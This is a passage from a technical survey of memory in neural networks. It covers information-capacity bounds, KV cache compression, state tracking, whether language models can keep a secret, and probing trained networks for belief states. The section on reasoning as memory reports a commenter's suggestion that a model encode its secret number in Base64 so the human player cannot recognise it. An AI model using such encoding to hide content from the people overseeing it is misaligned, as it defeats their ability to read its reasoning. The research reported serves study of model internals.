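Noise reduces the capacity further. If each number lies between −1 and 1 and noise blurs any two values less than 0.1 apart, there are about 21 usable levels, or 4.4 bits per number, whatever format stores it. Fading has a similar effect. If a layer multiplies its memory by 0.99 at each step, an item shrinks to 0.00004 of its original size after 1,000 steps. The gap between neighboring 16-bit numbers near 1 is about 0.001, so adding what remains of the item to such a number doesn't change it. Many networks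 can set the fading rate at each step, but they have to learn when to do so, and the LSTM agents failed to carry one bit through a long corridor even though they had room for thousands.

### Copying and looking things up

By the earlier counting arguments, a recurrent network that must repeat a random text without error, or look up any single item in it, needs a state that grows in proportion to the text's length. For lookup, this holds even if the network may make some errors.

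The standard proof comes from communication complexity, which studies how much information two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. In the INDEX problem, Alice has a string of n bits and Bob has a position in it. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit at his position. Since Alice doesn't know the position, her message has to work for all of them. The earlier inequality for the average error on a query about n random signs, h(p) ≥ 1 − B/n, also applies here. Alice must send at least 0.08n bits for Bob to be right two thirds of the time, and at least 0.53n bits for 90 percent of the time.

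Alice can run a recurrent network on her string of n random bits and send Bob the hidden state, and Bob can then run the network on his question, which asks for one of the bits. If the hidden state holds d numbers of p bits each, this message is dp bits long, so the network can answer 90 percent of such questions correctly only if dp is at least 0.53n. With 128 numbers of 32 bits each, it can reach that accuracy on strings of at most about 7,700 random bits, however many parameters it has.

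The memory the network needs depends on whether the question comes before or after the text. If the question comes first, the network only has to count down to the right position and store the bit there, which takes about 20 bits of memory for a string of a million bits.

A transformer avoids the limit because its record grows with the text. It can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and writing the token that followed them. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. In their 2024 tests of pretrained language models, transformers also did far better at copying and retrieval than state space models, a family of recurrent networks. Many later models combine recurrent and attention layers.

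### What a transformer carries from one token to the next

A transformer that writes text processes each token as follows.

1. It turns the token into a vector.
2. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value from the vector, and stores the key and value.
3. It compares the query with every key stored in that layer, and averages the stored values with weights proportional to exp(q·k/√d).
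4. It uses this average to revise the vector, which then goes to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, it converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one.

The chosen token is then processed in the same way. The final vector does not return to the first layer, so only the text and the stored keys and values, known as the key-value cache, remain from earlier steps. The model has no separate fixed-size vector that it rewrites as it goes.

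In a configuration that Merrill and colleagues give, the cache for one full-attention layer stores 8,192 numbers, or 131,072 bits, per token. At 32,768 tokens, it takes up 512 MiB, compared with 1.05 MiB for one of their recurrent layers. But the cache contains no more information than the text. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the tokens and the fixed weights fully determine the cache. Randomness enters only through the choice of each token, which the text records. A model that loses its cache can rebuild it by rereading the text.

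Whether a transformer has a hidden state depends on the definition, so descriptions of this arrangement can seem to conflict. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "fundamentally stateless" because each request starts the computation afresh. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, call the cache the model's "working memory of the past".

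| Definition of a hidden state | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A vector of fixed size that the network updates at each step | Has one | Has none |
| Anything that determines future outputs, given future inputs | The hidden state | The cache, or the text behind it |
| Information that the visible text does not determine | None | None |

Transformers have no hidden state under the first definition. Their cache is a hidden state only under the second, and it differs from a recurrent state because it grows and its old entries do not change. Under the third definition, neither transformers nor recurrent networks have a hidden state if all their inputs and outputs are visible.

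The cache can still hold results that do not appear in the text. After reading a list of prices, for instance, a model may have computed their sum without writing it down. The text determines the sum, but a reader would have to add up the prices to find it.

### How far the cache can shrink

Engineers try to replace the cache with a smaller summary because it takes up so much space. In *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, Haris and Onak (2025) prove a limit on this compression by reduction from INDEX. Alice now has a table of bits with n rows and d columns, and Bob wants to know one entry.

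1. Alice and Bob agree in advance on n key vectors of length d that are almost perpendicular to one another.
2. Alice pairs each key with one row of her table, which serves as its value. She feeds the pairs to the compression algorithm and sends Bob the contents of its memory.
3. Bob enters a long query vector that points along the key for the row he wants.
4. The attention weights then fall almost entirely on that row, so Bob can read the entry from the output.

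With 1,000 rows and the query length used in the proof, the correct row gets a weight of at least 0.999. Bob can thus read any of the nd bits, so the algorithm's memory must hold on the order of nd bits. The same bound holds when the algorithm only approximates the attention output, and when the attention pattern is sparse but unstructured.

The proof uses n almost perpendicular vectors, which exist only if d is at least on the order of log n. In lower dimensions, the keys are closer together and an algorithm can merge them. Haris and Onak show that memory of order d·e^d is necessary in this case, and that an existing method achieves it.

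These bounds treat the keys and values as arbitrary vectors, but a real model computes them from tokens. Storing only the text takes about 17 bits per token, nearly 8,000 times less than one layer's cache in the configuration above, but the model must then recompute the cache before using it, which takes time. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) ties the number of bits needed to rebuild the cache exactly to the entropy of each token given the earlier ones, so predictable text takes even fewer bits. Storing fewer bits than the entropy of the text loses information that could be needed to answer a later question.

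Whether that loss matters depends on the queries that follow. Haverbeck and colleagues study summaries that keep a limited number of weighted key-value pairs. If attention can pick out single tokens and nothing is known about future queries, no method can in general guarantee a better error rate than keeping a random sample. Errors can be much smaller if it is known how likely different queries are. A text with a few important passages among many interchangeable ones compresses well if most queries are about those passages, but a table in which any entry may be queried does not.

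### Storing the past and updating a state

A transformer can have all the relevant information in its cache and still fail to work out the current situation. Suppose five differently colored balls lie under five cups, and a text lists a long series of swaps. There are 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits are enough to store the current one. A recurrent network can update the arrangement after every swap. A 32-layer transformer has the whole list in its cache, but it processes all positions in parallel, one layer at a time, so it gets 32 rounds of computation however long the list is.

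According to results that Merrill and colleagues cite, transformers cannot robustly represent state-tracking tasks that require sequential computation. Such results depend on standard assumptions in complexity theory and apply to texts of unlimited length.

Some state-tracking tasks have shortcuts that avoid step-by-step updates. A transformer can find the current position of a switch that people set to "on" or "off" by attending only to the most recent setting. It can find out whether a string has an even number of 1s by averaging all the bits in one layer and working out the count from the average. The averaging shortcut becomes fragile in long strings, because one more 1 among 10,000 bits changes the average by only 0.0001.

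Tracking the cups has a shortcut too, but it needs more layers for longer lists. The model can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result is left. This takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. A model with a few dozen layers could therefore handle very long lists in principle, if training found this method.

Recurrent layers do not all track states equally well. The layers in Olmo Hybrid, a version of a design called Gated DeltaNet, update their matrix S by

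S_t = α S_(t−1) (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, k has length 1, and the network chooses α and β between 0 and 1 at each step. When both are close to 1 and v is zero, the update reverses the part of the memory that lies along k. Reversing a number at every 1 keeps track of whether the count is even. If k points along the difference between two coordinates, the same update swaps those coordinates, just as two cups change places. Without the factor 2, the update could shrink this part of the memory but not reverse it. Merrill and colleagues note that linear attention and Mamba, another recurrent design, cannot express state tracking of this kind.

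Some tasks need both state tracking and recall. For example, a model might have to predict the output of a program that assigns values to many variables, repeatedly changes which variable a pointer refers to, and then prints that variable's value. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that, under standard assumptions, neither a pure transformer nor a pure Gated DeltaNet can express this task, but a hybrid of the two can. The recurrent layers track the pointer, and the attention layers look up the value. A few attention layers may be enough for recall alone, since *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites evidence that even a small share of attention layers closes much of the gap to transformers.

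Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3, a similar transformer. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark for long texts. YaRN and DroPE are methods of adapting a model to longer texts.

| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
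| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The recurrent layers replaced sliding-window layers, which attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. Both models have full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers. The results therefore show that recurrent layers can be more useful than short windows on long texts, but not that they can replace full attention. On the shortest texts, which fit in the window, the transformer did better. A hybrid's memory still grows with the text, about a quarter as fast as that of a model with full attention in every layer.

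### When a linear recurrence can track the belief

Recurrent layers whose updates are linear in the old state are fast to train, but the belief update is not linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, identify environments where this does not matter. They represent the belief by one number per hidden state, called a logit. Taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. In terms of the vector w of logits, Bayes' rule becomes

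w_t = log(T exp(w_(t−1))) + log(observation probabilities),

where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. In general, the logarithm of a sum stands in the way of a linear update. But if every state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one, then each sum has a single term. The logarithm and exponential cancel, leaving T w_(t−1). A linear recurrence then reproduces the logits exactly, with as many numbers as there are hidden states.

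If actions affect the transitions, the matrix depends on the latest action, and the theorem requires every action to map the states one-to-one. If the transitions are the same at every step, the result also covers deterministic environments in which several states merge. The network then needs the last few observations and the step number as inputs.

In the earlier example with a rewarded side and a sensor, random transitions make the update nonlinear. If the side never switched, each reading would add log 4 to the log odds or subtract it, which is a linear update. With a switching probability of 0.1, log odds of 1.39 fall to 1.05 before the next reading, a reduction of about a quarter. No single multiplier can produce both that change and the drop from log odds of 10 to 2.20, which occurs because no agent can be more than 90 percent sure after a possible switch.

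The exact result also assumes unlimited precision, because the gap between logits can grow without limit, like the running count of heads and tails.

For transitions that are random with only a small probability ε, Zhao and colleagues propose a linear filter that forgets slowly. At each step, it updates the logits according to the usual transition, multiplies them by 1 − δ, and adds δ times the evidence from the new observation. A smaller δ averages out more noise but slows recovery after an unexpected transition. If δ is proportional to 1/log(1/ε), the filter's long-run error in identifying the state is at most of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as the best possible error. This result also requires that every observation be possible in every state that keeps recurring, and that the observations eventually distinguish these states.

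In a test game with 12 positions on a ring, agents using this filter quickly learned to play well. Agents using the exact logits learned slowly because the logits kept drifting downward, but converting them to probabilities gave the best results. The researchers also trained two linear memories from scratch, and a standard layer called S5 needed 256 numbers to match a memory that had the form of their filter and used 12. An ordinary trained layer may therefore use far more numbers than are enough in theory.

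### Holding a secret without writing it

Asking a language model to think of a number tests whether it can commit to something that is not in the text. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation. Suppose two secret words fit the conversation so far, but the next question has a different correct answer for each. The agent's reply has the same probabilities whichever word it supposedly chose, so it cannot be reliably correct for both. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such agent can leave more than one secret possible and also answer consistently with one fixed secret.

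The argument holds only if the secret can differ between two conversations with the same text. A host that always chooses 37 needs no private memory, yet a player who doesn't know the rule cannot guess the number in advance. A host could also calculate its number from the wording of the player's first message. A transformer could in principle compute such a number in an early layer, store it in the cache and read it later through attention, as a commenter argues under the post *There is no one there a simple experiment to convince*. But it cannot make a random choice and keep it without writing anything down.

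Models can represent content that they do not write. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports that models told to think of a concept while writing other text represented it more strongly than a baseline, and that this held even for a model with only 270 million parameters.

The post's own experiment tests for a commitment that follows from the text. It runs the models at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, so the same conversation should always continue the same way. A Mistral model said it had chosen a number from 1 to 100, then said in one continuation that the number was above 50 and in another that it was not. Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results. Another commenter notes that rounding errors can make commercial models vary slightly even at temperature zero, but those errors should not change the answers of a model that has firmly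 chosen a number.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. For an honest player with a number in mind, the probabilities of "yes" across the ten numbers must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said "no".

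A total close to 1 does not show that a model has chosen a number, since a model that says "yes" at random one time in ten would also average a total of 1 across ten numbers. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.005 for numbers up to 40.

In another of their tests, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of known objects. It got through 13.5 percent of 200 games without contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a stable internal choice. But even when they told the model the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it succeeded in only 27.5 percent of games, so most of its failures in that condition must have had other causes.

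Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tests making a choice separately from remembering it in the newer models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. When the prompt told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that point, so no choice could have differed between runs. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models later gave it a probability of about 99.9 percent. When the software sampled a choice and added it to the text, they stuck to it about 99 percent of the time.

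Voice assistants still fail such tests. On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice as the host. The host chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. In every game, the assistant said it had chosen a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, the assistant said that only two digits were in the right place. At the end of four games, it named a number that contradicted most of its answers. In the other, it said it had forgotten the number.

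A host can avoid contradictions like these without having chosen a number, so they show more than a missing commitment. At each turn, it can pick a random number that fits all its earlier answers and reply as if that were the secret. In simulations by Kocakir and Ugurdag, games against such a host took an average of 5.92 guesses, the same as against an honest host. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a host has committed to a number. To stay consistent, though, a host without a number has to check its whole history every turn. One that did so on only 95 percent of turns, and ignored its history on the rest, contradicted itself in 12 percent of games.

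### Written reasoning as memory

Many models can write out private reasoning before they answer. This text can store a secret if the software keeps it. Baldelli and colleagues tested four models as hosts of Hangman and as patients with a hidden medical condition. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model for its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular one of five candidates. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed in the first branch. The table gives the range of pass rates across the four models, with 50 runs for each model and method.

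| What the model could see besides the conversation | Hangman | Medical condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Notes from retrieval systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The retrieval systems mainly stored what was said in the conversation, which did not include the secret. Rewritten notes worked about as well as the full reasoning and were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth as long. The lowest figures in the last two rows come from Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the condition.

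Written reasoning also lets a transformer update a state step by step. If it writes the arrangement of the cups after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time, and the number of computation rounds grows with the number of swaps. Huang and colleagues tested this by telling models to think of four numbers, duplicate them, and then move and remove numbers according to a series of instructions. The last number left should match one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26 percent of 150 trials, and most succeeded in less than 6 percent. Among models trained to reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 97 percent, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36 percent.

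Whether a model can use its reasoning as memory across turns depends on the software. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that many systems discard the reasoning after each turn, while some newer ones can keep it and newer Claude models do so by default. If the reasoning is kept, a developer can usually read the secret in it. But text can also store information in a form that is hard to read. One commenter on the online post suggests having the model write its number in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, so that the number stays in the conversation without the player recognizing it.

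## What trained networks are found to store

A network's capacity limits how much information it can carry forward but doesn't determine which information that is. Researchers investigate what a trained network stores by comparing its internal activity with quantities that would be useful in theory, such as the belief. Many of the networks in these studies learned to predict observations rather than to earn reward, and the two goals can require storing different information.

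### Memory for prediction

Two histories belong to the same causal state if every possible sequence of future observations has the same probability after both. An exact predictor cannot merge histories from different causal states, because some future sequence has different probabilities after them and a single forecast would be wrong for at least one. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of the long-run distribution over its causal states.

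*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Once an observer knows the process's position in the cycle, the history belongs to one of three equally frequent causal states, so the statistical complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

If an agent's actions affect what happens next, its forecasts have to be conditional on those actions. A predictive state is a list of such forecasts, for instance the probability that a robot will see a wall if it turns left and moves forward. If the environment has k hidden states, at most k well-chosen forecasts determine all the others, because the probability of any outcome is a weighted sum of the k probabilities that the belief assigns to the hidden states.

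Prediction can require more memory than control. Suppose a lamp in the corridor follows the cycle above, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Predicting the lamp takes 1.58 bits of memory that the agent doesn't need for choosing which way to turn.

Prediction can also require less memory than competent behavior. If the agent never observes its reward, and nothing it sees after the sign depends on whether the sign showed "left" or "right", then both signs lead to the same future observations and share a causal state. A memory that only predicts observations could therefore lose the one bit that the task requires. This cannot happen if the reward counts as an observation, because the causal state is then an information state and is enough for optimal control, although it may still separate histories that behavioral memory merges.

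### Three states to generate, infinitely many to predict

Mess3 is a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. In the version that Shai and colleagues use, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. A machine with three memory states can generate these sequences.

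An observer who sees only the letters has to infer the state by Bayes' rule. The table shows the result when the observer starts with even odds and sees only A's.

| A's in a row | Belief in state A | Probability that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 1 | 0.8500 | 0.6737 |
| 2 | 0.9747 | 0.7558 |
| 3 | 0.9879 | 0.7646 |
| 4 | 0.9892 | 0.7654 |

Each additional A raises the forecast slightly, so no two of these histories share a causal state. An exact predictor therefore needs infinitely many memory states. The exact belief almost never repeats in the long run, so the statistical complexity is also infinite. The generator needs only three states because it has direct access to its own state.

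Approximate prediction takes far less memory. After three A's, further A's change the forecast by at most 0.001, so a predictor can give all longer runs the same memory state and lose almost no accuracy.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each letter maps the set of possible beliefs to a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so the beliefs form a fractal when plotted together, with similar patterns at ever smaller scales.

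### The fractal inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in a small transformer they had trained to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences, without showing it the hidden states. The network had four layers and processed up to ten letters at a time. It represented each position by a vector of 64 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer revises.

For every possible input, the researchers recorded the vector after the last layer and calculated the correct belief. They then fitted a linear probe, which estimates each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the vector's 64 numbers plus a constant. The estimates reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

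A flexible enough probe could produce the expected fractal by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe placed every point near the center of the triangle.

The Mess3 result is less surprising than it looks. For this process, the probability of each letter is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the corresponding state, so an accurate forecast determines the belief exactly. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore encode the belief in some form in its last layer. The experiment also shows that this form is simple enough for a linear probe to read.

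The paper's other process, RRXOR, is a stronger test. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer needs to remember it to predict the third. An observer can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the beliefs themselves explained 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between the forecasts explained 31%. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, but all the layers together did.

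A recurrent network that predicts RRXOR perfectly has to keep these distinctions, because it cannot recover a bit it has dropped. A transformer can reread earlier bits, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much less obvious for transformers. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore does not require the linear form, though training tends to produce it.

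A successful probe shows that information is available in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the information.

### Simpler explanations for a successful probe

A network may also appear to track beliefs when it does something simpler. A language model could predict such sequences well from only the most recent tokens, so *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares the models with predictors that see only the last k tokens. This comparison is important for processes like Mess3, where old tokens soon stop mattering, so a short window gives nearly the right belief.

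*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) shows that much of a probe's success can come from the model recognizing the current state. One language model generated text under the influence of a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A second model learned from this text, and a linear probe could read the belief over the eight states from its activity. The probe also did well on a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, because after enough tokens the text makes the current state clear. The paper attributes the difference in R², about 0.08, to the second model having learned which state can follow which.

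### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, but a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch on the Mess3 process. They varied α, the probability that a state emits its own letter, and x, the probability of moving to each of the other states.

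They found that the layer works in two stages. The attention step starts from even odds and adds a correction for each letter. Each correction is the change that letter would justify if it were the only evidence, multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step back. The MLP, a small network that acts on each position separately, then adjusts the result toward the correct belief.

The sum of corrections differs from the belief given by Bayes' rule, under which each letter's effect depends on the letters before it. A second A should raise the belief less when it is already high than when it is low. The table compares the two calculations for α = 0.6 and x = 0.15.

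| Letters seen | Sum of separate corrections | Correct belief in state A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AAA | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Long run of A's | 0.93 | 0.82 |

With the settings that Shai and colleagues used, two A's would give a sum of 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the sum matched the network's activity after the attention step closely when α was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less well outside this range.

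The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative, so an A makes state A less likely one step later but more likely two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot alternate between adding and subtracting. Networks with one head performed worse on such processes. In networks with two heads, one supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

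In a one-layer transformer, each cached key and value depends only on a single token and its position. The cache therefore doesn't store beliefs, and the network recomputes the belief at every position. Finding a belief in the residual stream does not show that the network carries it from one step to the next.

### Separate beliefs about interacting agents

Storing a belief about several things at once can take very many numbers. If the things are independent, storing a separate belief about each is enough, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers do this. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the result to agents that influence one another.

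In Ehrlich and colleagues' basic setup, two simulated agents form a loop in which each one's output is the other's next input. An observer sees all the outputs but not the agents' internal states. Although the agents interact, the observer can update its belief about each one separately, because everything that passes between them is visible. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that the two beliefs stay independent if they start out independent.

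The memory saved by keeping a separate belief about each agent, instead of one joint belief, grows quickly with the number of agents. In another of their setups, N agents pass messages around a ring. Each agent has three internal states and three possible latest actions, which makes nine combinations. A belief over these takes eight numbers, since the nine probabilities sum to one. Separate beliefs about all N agents therefore take 8N numbers, while a joint belief takes 9^N − 1.

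| Agents | Numbers for separate beliefs | Numbers for a joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

This uses fewer numbers but does not reduce the information that memory must hold. With three agents, the 24 numbers determine all 728, so both formats distinguish the same histories and need the same minimum number of memory states for a given accuracy.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained transformers on these sequences and counted the independent directions needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in the last layer. For three to five agents, the count was within one of the number needed to represent separate beliefs. Representing joint beliefs would have required 2.5 to 11 times as many directions.

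Hiding one agent's outputs removes the advantage, because the observer can no longer update the beliefs separately. In another task with two agents, hiding one agent's outputs reduced the information in the input but made the representation more complex. With all outputs visible, 8 directions explained 95 percent of the variation in the correct beliefs, compared with about 22 when one agent's outputs were hidden. Trained networks needed an average of 16 directions with all outputs visible and 27 or 28 with one agent's hidden.

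### Testing whether the network uses the belief

For a loop that combined a Mess3 agent with a simpler two-state agent, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992. Part of this success did not depend on training, since a probe on the untrained network reached an R² of at least 0.83 when the agents swapped roles. The sequences had only eight tokens, and the latest token alone probably carried much of the relevant information. Probe results are therefore hard to interpret without a comparison to an untrained network.

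The researchers then replaced the part of the network's final vector that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence, leaving the belief about the other agent unchanged. If the network uses these beliefs, its output should become the correct forecast for the new combination. The edit closed about 98 percent of the gap between the original output and that forecast. Edits that moved the belief only part of the way produced forecasts close to the correct ones for the intermediate beliefs.

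These edits give much better evidence than a probe alone that the network uses the beliefs it stores, but they did not always work. In two loops that included a different two-state agent, the edits closed 69 to 90 percent of the gap to the target output in three cases and moved the output further from the target in the fourth. Ehrlich and colleagues have not explained these failures. They also found that the directions a probe reads from can have little effect on the output, and their edits worked only after they fitted a map in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activity.

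The edits came after the last layer, when only the conversion to next-token probabilities remained. They therefore test how the network turns a belief into a forecast, but not whether it uses that belief to form later ones, as a memory would have to.

### Agents trained by reward

An agent trained by reward has no direct incentive to predict its observations. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst tested whether such agents still come to represent the belief. They trained five types of recurrent network on T-mazes and a navigation task called Mountain Hike to estimate the expected return of each action. They estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state and the correct belief at intervals during training.

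During training, the networks stored more information about variables that matter for control and less about irrelevant ones. Networks that stored more of the relevant information also earned higher returns. This agrees with the theory, since an agent needs only the part of the belief that affects its choices.

Mutual information detects any statistical relationship, so it cannot show that the network uses the belief or represents it in a simple form. It also depends on the agent's policy, because the policy determines which histories occur. A policy that leads to more varied beliefs can raise the mutual information even if the network encodes each history as before.

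Other trained agents retain a lot of information they do not need. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built fully and partially observed versions of ten games and trained agents with seven kinds of memory. In the fully observed version, the current screen contains everything relevant, and a direct connection let the policy bypass the memory. They measured how strongly each past screen influenced the agent's estimate of future reward. In every game and with every kind of memory, screens from the first two thirds of the episode had a substantial influence.

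Retaining information about past screens can be harmful. When Wang and colleagues added noise to a single past screen, some agents changed their preferred actions many steps later. Shuffling the first few screens had similar effects, even though each screen was normal. A recurrent network can carry the disturbance in its hidden state long after the screen has passed.

The two studies are compatible, because information about an irrelevant variable can fall during training without reaching zero. Together they suggest that reward training favors useful information but does not reliably remove the rest. What a trained agent stores is therefore a poor guide to the minimum memory its task requires.

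Returns also do not show what the memory contributes. Two memory designs that Wang and colleagues tested had average returns of 0.469 and 0.471 on the partially observed games. The first design's return fell less when the researchers hid part of the state, but it had been lower on the fully observed games, so the two designs ended up almost equal.

### Storing the value gradient

Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) propose in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a recurrent policy does not need the whole belief. Their theory concerns continuous control, such as steering a robot, where the agent minimizes a cost. In the systems they consider, the best action depends on the co-state, which measures how much a small change in each state variable would change the future cost. A variable that never affects the cost has a co-state of zero, so a policy could ignore it.

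A recurrent policy can provably track the co-state exactly in linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. In these systems, the co-state is a fixed matrix P times the agent's estimate of the state. The derivation assumes that P is invertible, so the co-state contains the same information as the estimate, and storing it instead saves no memory.

Leeftink and colleagues tested the idea on a two-variable model of a nerve cell, in which the agent sees only a noisy voltage and has to bring the cell to rest. They calculated the optimal co-states and used linear probes to look for them in hidden states of 64 numbers. The co-state depends on the cell's state, so a memory that tracked only the cell's state would also allow a good estimate of the co-state. They therefore used a linear probe on the true state as a benchmark, which had an R² of 0.870 on the optimal runs, and recalculated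 it for the states that each policy visited. The table shows average results over ten training runs.

| Type of recurrent network | R² for the co-state, reward only | Difference from benchmark | R² for the state, reward only | R² for the co-state, with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.810 | 0.932 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.929 | 0.950 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.960 | 0.915 |
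| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.953 | 0.920 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.947 | 0.867 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.959 | 0.920 |

With reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the benchmark. In all six types, the probes recovered the state better than the co-state, so the evidence fits ordinary state estimation at least as well. Nonlinear functions of the state could also explain the S6 result, since a hidden state of 64 numbers can contain them and a linear probe could combine them to beat a benchmark that uses the state alone.

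When the researchers also trained the hidden state to match an estimate of the co-state, the match improved for every network type except LRU, where it barely changed (last column). The same training raised average returns on two humanoid walking tasks for all three types tested there. Co-states are thus a useful training target, but most networks do not learn to store them without this added training.

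### Extracting a small controller

One can try to replace a network's memory with a much smaller one instead of interpreting it. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do this in three steps in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

1. They train a recurrent network by reward in a simulation of a known POMDP.
2. They record its observations and actions, and train a second network to imitate them using a fixed number of memory states.
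3. They convert the second network into a finite-state controller and calculate its value from the model.

The controller's value is exact, but the researchers could only estimate the original network's value by simulation. The table compares the two values for controllers with three memory states. The figures are averages over the middle half of ten training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Hidden states | Recurrent network | Three-state controller |
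|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Three memory states, or 1.58 bits, preserve most of the network's performance even with half a million hidden states. This count excludes the current observation, which can be very informative. Evade-n17, for example, has 158,000 different observations. The controllers can also make random choices.

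Hudák and colleagues chose three memory states themselves, so two, or even one, might do as well. A controller that matches the network can also still be far from optimal. On rocks-16, a conventional planner reached −36.91, far better than either the network or the controller.

Small controllers did not always perform as well as the original networks. In a harder setting, the researchers scored a single policy on whichever POMDP in a family it handled worst. On a family of 7,056 avoidance tasks, the gap between the extracted controllers and the network widened as the network improved. An imitating network with continuous memory instead of a few discrete states matched the original, so the limit on memory caused the gap, rather than a failure to learn from the recordings.

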